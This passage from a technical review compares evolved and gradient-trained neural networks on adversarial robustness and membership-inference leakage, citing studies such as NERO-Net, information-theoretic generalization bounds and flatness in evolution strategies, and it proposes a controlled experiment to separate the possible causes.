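The 2022 study also shows how easily a tester can mistakenly use changes that are too small. The NSGA-Net models rescale each image before the first layer, which makes any change about four times as large. When the researchers applied the same numerical limits after this rescaling, the changes to the original image were only about a quarter as large. The accuracy of the last network in the table then rose from 0.2% to about 40% under the strongest L2 attack.

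Evolving these networks for accuracy alone therefore gave them no real protection against attacks. It didn't make them unusually fragile either, since the hand-designed network did no better.

### How NERO-Net searches

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, included robustness in the fitness. Their search on CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Start with the architecture of an NSGA-Net model and three mutated copies.
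2. Train each candidate by backpropagation on 43,000 ordinary images, for 10 minutes by default and at most 30.
3. Reject a candidate if its loss became infinite or undefined, or if it gives the same answer for more than 90% of images.
4. Measure the fitness of the others on 3,500 separate images.
5. Keep the best network as the parent and make four mutated offspring. Mutations can add, copy or remove layers, change connections, and alter settings such as the number of filters or the learning rate.
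6. Go back to step 2, for 100 generations in all.

The candidates never train on adversarial examples, because adversarial training would make it hard to tell how much of the robustness came from the architecture.

At first, fitness is just clean accuracy. This warm-up ends when the population's average reaches 80%, which took 29 generations in the slowest of five runs. From then on, fitness is a weighted harmonic mean of clean accuracy *C* and adversarial accuracy *A*:

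*F* = (1 + *β*²) × *CA*/(*C* + *β*²*A*)

*A* is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right after an FGSM attack. With *β* = 1, *C* = 0.8 and *A* = 0.3, the fitness is 2 × 0.24/1.1, or about 0.44, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a network can't make up for very poor robustness with high clean accuracy.

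Valentim and colleagues used *β* = 4, which gives clean accuracy more influence. The same network then has a fitness of about 0.73. Ten more points of clean accuracy would add 0.077, while ten more of adversarial accuracy would add only 0.027. With *β* = 1, the gains would be 0.014 and 0.097.

The rejection rule closes a loophole in the definition of *A*. A network that labels every image a cat gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and no attack can change its output, so its adversarial accuracy is 100%. With *β* = 1, its fitness would be 0.18, about twice that of a useful network with 80% clean and 5% adversarial accuracy. With *β* = 4, the useful network would have a much higher fitness, but time could still be wasted attacking degenerate networks.

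### What stronger attacks do to the network

The best network from the search had 87.5% clean accuracy and 33.3% adversarial accuracy under FGSM. Most of the leading candidates had used up their 30 minutes of training, so Valentim and colleagues retrained this architecture for much longer, still on ordinary images. Clean accuracy rose to 93.5% and adversarial accuracy to 47.9%. In a separate experiment, they trained it on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD, and it reached 40.4% accuracy against AutoAttack.

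These adversarial accuracies leave out images that the network got wrong before the attack. The table shows them multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives the percentage of all test images still classified correctly under attack and is easier to compare with other studies. The table also includes the NSGA-Net model that the search started from.

| Attack | NSGA-Net, standard training | NERO-Net, standard training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
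|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 93.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| FGSM | 38.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0 | 0.1 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| AutoAttack | not reported | not reported | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| L2, PGD, 20 steps | 0.3 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| L2, two attacks from AutoAttack | not reported | not reported | 51.6 | 59.7 |

When NERO-Net was trained without adversarial training, PGD reduced its accuracy from 93.5% to 0.1%. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be misleading to call this network robust. Its accuracy under the L2 limit was 8.1%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The DENSER case suggests that a stronger L2 attack might reduce it to zero.

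FGSM overstates robustness so much because its single large step works well only if the loss keeps rising in that direction. Suppose that changing one pixel by *d* changes the loss by *d* − 2*d*², where *d* = 1 is the largest change allowed. The slope at *d* = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to *d* = 1, where the loss is 1 lower and the altered image is easier to classify than the original. An attack with steps of 0.25 stops at *d* = 0.25, where the loss is highest.

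A search that scores candidates with FGSM can therefore raise their fitness by making the loss more curved around each image, even if adversarial examples remain just as close. Adversarial training on FGSM examples can have the same effect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that WideResNet-34, a hand-designed network, had 0.0% robust accuracy after training on one kind of one-step example and 53.7% after training on ten-step PGD examples.

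Valentim and colleagues had good reason to use FGSM in the search, because under a stronger attack nearly every candidate would have scored close to zero, leaving almost no differences to select on. Any search that uses only standard training faces this difficulty.

After adversarial training, the NSGA-Net model did 6 points better than NERO-Net against AutoAttack, although it has an eighth as many weights and its designers never selected for robustness. NERO-Net did 8 points better under the L2 limit, which its search hadn't used, but this result comes from a single evolved architecture.

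### Comparison with hand-designed networks

NERO-Net has 26.7 million weights, and smaller hand-designed networks have been more accurate under attack after similar adversarial training. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, trained on seven-step PGD examples. It classified 51.9% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with about 37.6% for NERO-Net.

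WRN-28-10 is closer in size, at 36.5 million weights. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists four versions of it that scored between 56.3% and 60.0% against AutoAttack. These versions had extra training data, so the gap to NERO-Net's 34.0% isn't only due to architecture.

Valentim and colleagues suggest that their network did poorly because a large network needs more data and its own training schedule. That may be part of the reason, though the results for WRN-28-10 show that size alone doesn't prevent good adversarial training.

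People can also find robust designs without evolution, through systematic experiments. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks on adversarial examples while varying their depth, width and building blocks. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, so architecture clearly matters once a network has adversarial training. Their best design reached 61.1% accuracy against AutoAttack without extra data.

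### Other evolutionary searches for robustness

*Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) describes an early search that scored each network by adding its accuracy on ordinary images to its accuracy on 2,812 adversarial images made for other networks. The evolved network misclassified 42% of those adversarial images, while networks from two other search methods misclassified 75% and 82%. Kotyan and Vargas concluded that the evolved architecture was inherently robust. But they used the same images to guide the search and to report the result, and they made no adversarial images for the evolved network itself. As with the linear 01-loss classifier described earlier, a direct attack might have done far more damage.

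Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, trained every candidate on adversarial examples and tested each one with an attack drawn at random from five. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a range of trade-offs between two goals, here clean accuracy and robustness. As a control, they also ran a search for clean accuracy alone. After the same brief adversarial training, the control network scored 37.0% under PGD, the best network from a search that used only FGSM scored 37.9%, and the best from the search with five attacks scored 39.7%. Including robustness in the fitness function seems to have helped, but the differences are small and each score comes from a single network.

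Some of Liu and Jin's other numbers are suspicious. The network that scored 39.7% under PGD scored 74.4% under BIM, which is the same attack without the random start. With the same step size and number of steps, the two scores shouldn't differ by 35 points, so something was probably wrong with the BIM test. With longer training, their best network reached 58.4% under 50-step PGD, 10 points more than a hand-designed ResNet-18. They didn't run AutoAttack, which would have been a better check on such a large advantage.

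Liu, Cheng and Jin reduced the computation this kind of search needs by adversarially training one large network that contains all the candidates, so that each candidate uses weights from it. Their most robust evolved network had 5.4 million weights and scored 52.7% under 100-step PGD, compared with 51.5% for ResNet-18. An advantage of about one point with half the weights is believable, but this study also lacks an AutoAttack result. Dong and colleagues describe other such searches, including TAM-NAS, which adds model size as a third goal, and G-RNA, which evolves networks that process graphs.

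### What to measure during the search and after it

A search can select directly for robustness only if its fitness function measures robustness, and how much this helps depends on how each candidate is trained. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained all 6,466 distinct architectures in a standard collection, so that anyone can simulate a search by looking up the results. They ran one evolutionary algorithm 100 times with each of three fitness measures. Selecting for clean accuracy gave networks that averaged 47.6% accuracy under PGD, and selecting for accuracy under FGSM or PGD gave 47.8%. The best architecture in the collection scored 48.2%. When every candidate has had adversarial training, clean accuracy is almost as good a fitness measure as robustness, at least among architectures as similar as these.

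Wu and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study that gave the same architectures standard training. The table shows how closely different measures agree on the ranking of the architectures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD, both after adversarial training | 0.998 |
| FGSM and PGD, both after standard training | 0.487 |
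| Clean accuracy after standard training, PGD after adversarial training | 0.970 |
| FGSM after standard training, PGD after adversarial training | 0.937 |

FGSM is therefore a good, faster substitute for PGD during a search if the candidates have had adversarial training, but a poor one otherwise. NERO-Net's score, FGSM after standard training, also predicted which architectures would be robust after adversarial training no better than clean accuracy did. These correlations cover the whole collection, including many weak architectures. The rankings agree less among the top architectures, which are the ones a search ends up comparing.

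A developer who plans to use adversarial training should therefore also use it to train the candidates during the search, and include accuracy under attack in their fitness. The final test has to be stronger than the attack used in the search, because selection favors networks that exploit weaknesses in that attack as well as networks that are robust. If the search used FGSM, the developer should test the finished network against PGD with several random starts and then AutoAttack, on images not used in the search.

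## Deciding whether the training method is the cause

Even a large, repeatable difference between an evolved network and a gradient-trained one wouldn't prove that evolution caused it. There are at least six possible explanations, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could check.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Less information | Leakage rises with the amount of information that selection takes from the scores | Change how much of each score the search uses |
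| Weaker fitting | The difference disappears at equal accuracy | Stop gradient descent early |
| Flatter solutions | The difference grows with the mutation size | Add noise to the weights during gradient descent |
| Gradient bias | Gradient descent finds fragile networks where robust ones exist, and evolution doesn't | Use artificial data that permit a robust network |
| Data | Similar alterations fool every accurate network | Try each network's adversarial examples on the others |
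| Architecture | Both methods give similar results on the same architecture | Train each architecture by both methods |

Leakage and vulnerability to altered inputs need separate tests, because improving one can worsen the other. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six defenses against altered inputs and found that all of them made membership inference easier. In the worst cases, the attack's advantage was 3.5 times as large as on an undefended network for CIFAR-10 and 4.5 times as large for a set of face photographs.

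### How much information selection can carry

The training data influence an evolutionary search only through the candidates' scores, and some searches use very little of the information in those scores. For example, a search might score 100 candidates in each of 50 generations, keep only the best one each time, and generate all its mutations from random seeds chosen without looking at the data. Anyone who knew the seeds and the list of 50 winners could rebuild the final network. There are 100⁵⁰ possible lists, so the search receives at most log₂(100⁵⁰), or 332 bits, of information about its data, about as much as 42 characters of plain text.

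Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that a limit on information is also a limit on overfitting. Their measure is the mutual information *I* between the training data and the finished network, in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). If each record's loss lies between 0 and 1, and there are *n* records, the average difference between test loss and training loss is at most

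√(*I*/2*n*)

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a search chooses among *k* networks that were fixed in advance. Each network's training loss differs from its test loss by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*). The largest of *k* such deviations is typically about √(2 ln *k*) standard deviations, or √(ln *k*/(2*n*)). Choosing one of *k* networks conveys at most ln *k* nats, so this matches the formula.

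The 332 bits are 230 nats. For the 120 iris flowers in the EONS experiments, this limits the average generalization gap to 0.98, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. The limit is 0.50 for 455 breast cancer cases and 0.044 for 60,000 handwritten digits. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a limit of 0.044 means the average gap is at most 4.4 percentage points.

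The same number, *I*, also limits membership inference. A record shares information with the network only if it was in the training data. The training records are independent of each other, so the amounts they share add up to at most *I*, or *I*/*n* each on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the maximum advantage for any attack is again √(*I*/2*n*). With 60,000 records, even an attacker who knows the weights and the seeds could be right at most 52.2% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. By a similar calculation, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could find more than about 0.5% of the members.

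These limits are averages, so one unusual record could still decide which candidate wins and be badly exposed. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) improves the bound by using the information about each record separately, which is closer to what a membership attacker tries to learn.

Most searches also use more information than which candidate won. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens for 100 candidates, 50 generations and 60,000 records.

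| What the search uses | Maximum information | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | 332 bits | 0.044 |
| The order of all 100 candidates | 26,238 bits | 0.39 |
| The exact accuracy of all 100 candidates | 79,363 bits | 0.68 |

For longer runs, the formula soon gives a limit too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues evolved their digit classifier over 2,000 updates, with 10,000 candidates in each. Even if their evolution strategy (ES) had used only the order of the scores, the formula would give a limit of 37.

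Limited information is therefore a good explanation only for short runs with strict selection on large data sets. It can't explain the low attack scores on the iris and breast cancer data sets, where the guarantee is weak or absent even for the most restricted search. A small network also limits information, whatever the training method. For example, a network with a fixed layout and 40 weights of 8 bits each can hold at most 320 bits.

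Gradient descent has no comparably small limit, but that doesn't mean it stores more. A researcher could test the explanation by running the same genetic algorithm twice, once choosing parents by exact scores and once by scores rounded to a few levels. If the amount of information in the scores is the cause, the network trained with exact scores should leak more than the other when both are equally accurate.

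### Gradient-free networks that fit every example

An evolved network may leak less simply because it has learned less. The natural comparison is a network trained by gradient descent but stopped early, which also hasn't fitted its data closely. If the two leak equally at the same test accuracy, developers could get the same protection from early stopping with far less computation.

Random search offers another test of the idea, because it can produce networks that fit their training data without using gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they call guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. With 2 to 32 training examples from two classes, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test images as gradient-trained ones with similar training loss.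 Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization doesn't depend on gradient descent. In their view, networks that generalize well take up most of the space of weights that fit the data.

Later work has narrowed that conclusion. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) cite a 2024 study by Peleg and Hein, who found that guess-and-check networks generalized worse than gradient-trained ones. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to the choice of starting weights and the way losses were scaled. Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to 600 training images. Guess-and-check would take far too long at that size, so they used a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each level of test accuracy. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smallest of their three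 architectures, which had about 76,000 weights.

| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The random networks got every training image right. With 600 MNIST images, their generalization gap was therefore 25 points, while the gap for gradient descent was at most 11.5. By Yeom and colleagues' formula, the simplest membership attack would have an advantage of 0.25 against the random networks and at most 0.115 against those trained by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues didn't run such an attack, and random networks differ from evolved ones. But their results make it unlikely that removing gradients is enough to reduce leakage. The difference between the two methods shrank as the training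 set grew, so it may be small on large data sets.

The theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove that a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data will generalize if there are enough examples and a much smaller network could fit the same data. This remains true when a small share of the training labels are wrong.

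Their result on wrong labels also implies that a network can leak information about its training data even if it was trained without gradients. The random network repeats every wrong label in its training data but usually gives the right answer on other inputs, so an attacker could easily detect the mislabeled records.

Moshruba and Parsa attribute the low attack scores of their evolved networks to the learning algorithm, but weaker fitting is a simpler explanation.

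### Why ES prefers flat regions

An ES improves the average fitness of the candidates around the parent, so it favors regions where changing the weights does little harm. For small mutations, that average is approximately

*f*(θ) − (*σ*²/2) tr(*Q*)

Here *f*(θ) is the parent's fitness, *σ* the mutation size, and tr(*Q*) the sum of the downward curvatures in all directions. Suppose network A has a fitness of 100 and a total curvature of 200,000, while network B has a fitness of 90 and a total curvature of 50,000. With a mutation size of 0.02, the offspring's average fitness is 60 for A and 80 for B, so ES favors B. With a mutation size of 0.002, the averages are 99.6 and 89.9, so ES favors A.

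*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this preference on an artificial problem with two weights, where fitness is high on a ring and zero in the hole at its center. With large mutations, ES moved the parent into the hole because most of the candidates around it landed on the ring. With very small mutations, the parent stopped at the edge of the hole, as gradient ascent did.

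Lehman and colleagues then trained ten controllers for a simulated walking humanoid with each of three methods: ES, a genetic algorithm, and the policy-gradient method TRPO. All the controllers had the same architecture, with about 167,000 weights, and similar scores. The researchers added random noise to each controller's weights 1,000 times and compared the median score with the original. The ES controllers kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The TRPO controllers came second, ahead of the genetic algorithm's controllers even when the noise added to the latter was about one-ninth as large.

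The genetic algorithm did worst, so tolerance of weight noise isn't a general benefit of evolution. ES probably gained it by averaging over large mutations. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that as the population grows, ES becomes equivalent to estimating slopes from differences in score. That doesn't contradict Lehman and colleagues, because those differences are measured over steps the same size as the mutations, and the smoothing disappears only when the mutations shrink. According to *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025), the smoothed gradient differs from the ordinary one by an amount proportional to *σ*².

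A network that tolerates changes to its weights better than another does not necessarily tolerate changes to its input better. Suppose a network has one hidden unit that multiplies its input by *w*, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies the rest by *v*. The settings *w* = 1, *v* = 1 and *w* = 10, *v* = 0.1 give the same output for every input, so the same altered inputs fool both networks. But the first network is much flatter, meaning that its output changes less when its weights change. If the input is 1 and each weight can change by up to 0.1, the first network's output stays between 0.81 and 1.21, while the second's can be anything from 0 to 2.02.

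Lehman and colleagues speculate that controllers in flat regions might also tolerate other kinds of noise better, and that their weights might need less precision. A network whose weights need fewer bits might store less about its training records, but this is also untested.

Researchers can use backpropagation to separate the effect of flatness from the effect of training without derivatives. At each step, they add random noise to the weights, compute the gradient at the noisy weights, and use it to update the original weights. Averaged over the noise, this is the same gradient that evolution strategies (ES) estimate. If the resulting network is as private or robust as the ES network, the smoothing from the noise is the cause.

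### Theorems about gradient descent and fragile networks

Gradient descent can converge to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes of data. The proof assumes that the training inputs are *d*-dimensional vectors of length √*d*, nearly at right angles to each other.

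Suppose *d* is 400 and there are 100 training inputs at exact right angles to one another. Each input has length 20, and any two are about 28 apart. In a robust network, each training input can have its own hidden unit, which responds only to inputs close to that training input. Changing the network's answer on any training input then takes an alteration of length 10 or more.

A linear classifier can also fit these data, by adding up the training inputs of one class and subtracting those of the other. An alteration of length 2 changes its answers, because the alteration pushes slightly against all 100 training inputs at once and the small effects add up.

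Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to networks with the same weakness as the linear classifier. If there are *m* training inputs and each class contains at least a fixed share of them, a single alteration changes the network's answer on all *m* inputs. The length of this alteration is at most a constant times √(*d*/*m*), regardless of the number of hidden units. They assume infinitely small steps and a loss, such as the logistic loss, that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident.

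That loss keeps the weights growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Their proportions settle to values that meet the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. In the example, the squared weights of the robust network sum to about 200, but two ReLU units can reproduce the linear classifier with a sum of about 2. Small weights favor units that many examples share, which makes the network fragile.

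This theorem covers only small training sets and alterations to the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that form *k* clusters whose centers are nearly at right angles. The gradient-trained network classifies new inputs accurately, but a single alteration of length at most a constant times √(*d*/*k*) fools it on nearly all of them. A robust network exists for the same data and withstands alterations of length up to √*d*/8. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also much harder to fool than the gradient-trained network.

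Robust classifiers exist in these cases, so the data can't be the only cause of fragility. But the proofs cover only shallow networks and data with unusually little overlap, and they assume that training continues until the loss approaches zero. They also don't show that evolution would do better. An ES with small mutations and the same loss roughly follows the gradient, so it should produce a similar network. If fitness is accuracy, then once all the answers are right, selection doesn't favor shrinking the weights further relative to the margin or giving each example its own unit.

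The 100-input example would make a good first test because it needs little compute. A network with 100 hidden units has about 40,000 weights, few enough for ES or a genetic algorithm. The researcher would train networks by each method until they fit the data, then look for the shortest change to an input that changes their answers. If the evolved networks withstand changes of length close to 10 and the gradient-trained ones fail near 2, that would be strong evidence of gradient bias.

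### Fragility from the data or the architecture

On real images, the vulnerability may come from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain faint patterns that help predict the right class but are easy to alter. They slightly changed images so that a network assigned them to a different class, relabeled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary test images much better than chance. If such patterns cause the vulnerability, an evolved network that relies on them for accuracy will be vulnerable too.

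The architecture is another possible cause. Daniely and Mehalel's result on untrained convolutional networks, described in the introduction, is one of several proofs that small alterations can fool networks with random weights. Vardi and colleagues point out that trained networks aren't random, so these proofs don't establish why trained networks are vulnerable.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' random search results still hold with a different loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. This suggests that the architecture strongly influences which functions a search finds, whether or not it uses gradients. In a talk about their work, Chiang and colleagues suggested that image classifiers might be vulnerable because non-robust networks occupy far more of the weight space than robust ones. If so, evolution would also usually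 find a vulnerable network, unless its fitness function rewarded robustness.

When a method such as EONS evolves the architecture along with the weights, a fair comparison needs four networks. The researcher trains both the evolved architecture and the one normally used for gradient training, each once by evolution and once by surrogate gradients. If leakage depends mainly on the architecture, the training method isn't the main cause.

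### A controlled experiment

The following design changes only how training finds the weights and keeps the network, data and loss the same. Xue and colleagues did not isolate the training method this way in their comparison of error-count networks.

1. **Network.** Use the smaller of the digit classifiers that Zhang and colleagues evolved, with 28,938 weights. ES reached about 99% accuracy with it, so a match with gradient descent is realistic. Its units must have usable derivatives, so that the same white-box attacks work on every version.
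2. **Data.** Set aside a pool of 20,000 MNIST images and give 5% of them wrong labels. Train each network on a random 5,000 images from the pool. The wrong labels provide leakage that a good attack should detect.
3. **Training.** Train 128 networks with each method in the table below. Use cross-entropy loss throughout, and give the methods the same sets of training images and starting weights.
4. **Matching.** Save copies throughout training. Use separate validation images to pair each evolved network with a gradient-trained copy of equal accuracy. Then make a second set of pairs that also have equal generalization gaps, adjusting the strength of regularization if necessary.
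5. **Membership inference.** Run LiRA on each network, with the other 127 from the same method as shadow models. About 32 of the 128 will have trained on any given image. Report the attack AUC and the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, separately for correct and wrong labels.
6. **Altered inputs.** Run projected gradient descent from several starting points, then AutoAttack, then an attack that uses only the network's answers. Also test each network on the adversarial examples made for the others.

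| Training method | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Baseline |
| SGD with noise added to the gradient | Imitates the random errors in ES updates |
| SGD with noise added to the weights | Imitates the smoothing in ES |
| ES with small mutations | Removes derivatives with little smoothing |
| ES with large mutations | Removes derivatives and adds smoothing |
| Genetic algorithm that keeps only the best candidate | Limits the information taken from the scores |

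With 5,000 members and 15,000 non-members, the standard error of one network's AUC is about 0.005, compared with 0.059 for the iris data. The comparison should still treat each training run as one observation, because AUCs can vary between networks trained by the same method by more than this standard error. The experiment needs a lot of computing power but is feasible for a small network. With 10,000 candidates per update, 2,000 updates and 50 images per score, training each ES network takes a billion runs of the classifier. A group with less computing power could start with SGD and large-mutation ES, and use RMIA, which needs fewer shadow models.

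If the evolved networks leak less than fully trained SGD networks, but no less than SGD copies with equal test accuracy, weaker fitting is the cause. If they still leak less at equal test accuracy, but not when the gap between training and test accuracy is also equal, evolution has a real advantage, which comes from overfitting less. Any difference that remains when both are equal would need another explanation.

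Flatness is the best explanation if the advantage grows with the mutation size and SGD with noisy weights has the same advantage. If SGD with noisy gradients does as well as ES, the random errors in the updates are responsible. The limited-information explanation gains support if the genetic algorithm leaks less than the other methods at equal accuracy and gap, and loses that advantage when its selection uses more detailed scores.

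If gradient bias makes networks vulnerable to altered inputs, all three SGD versions should fail under attacks that at least one evolved version withstands. The evolved version should also find the more robust solution in the 100-input test. If all six are equally vulnerable and the same adversarial examples fool them, the data or the architecture is the more likely cause. Repeating the experiment with a different architecture would help separate the two, because examples that also fool the new networks would suggest that the data is the cause.

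ES with very small mutations and a very large population should behave almost exactly like SGD. If their results clearly differ, the researcher should first look for an unintended difference in the setup, such as the step size or how each method draws its batches.
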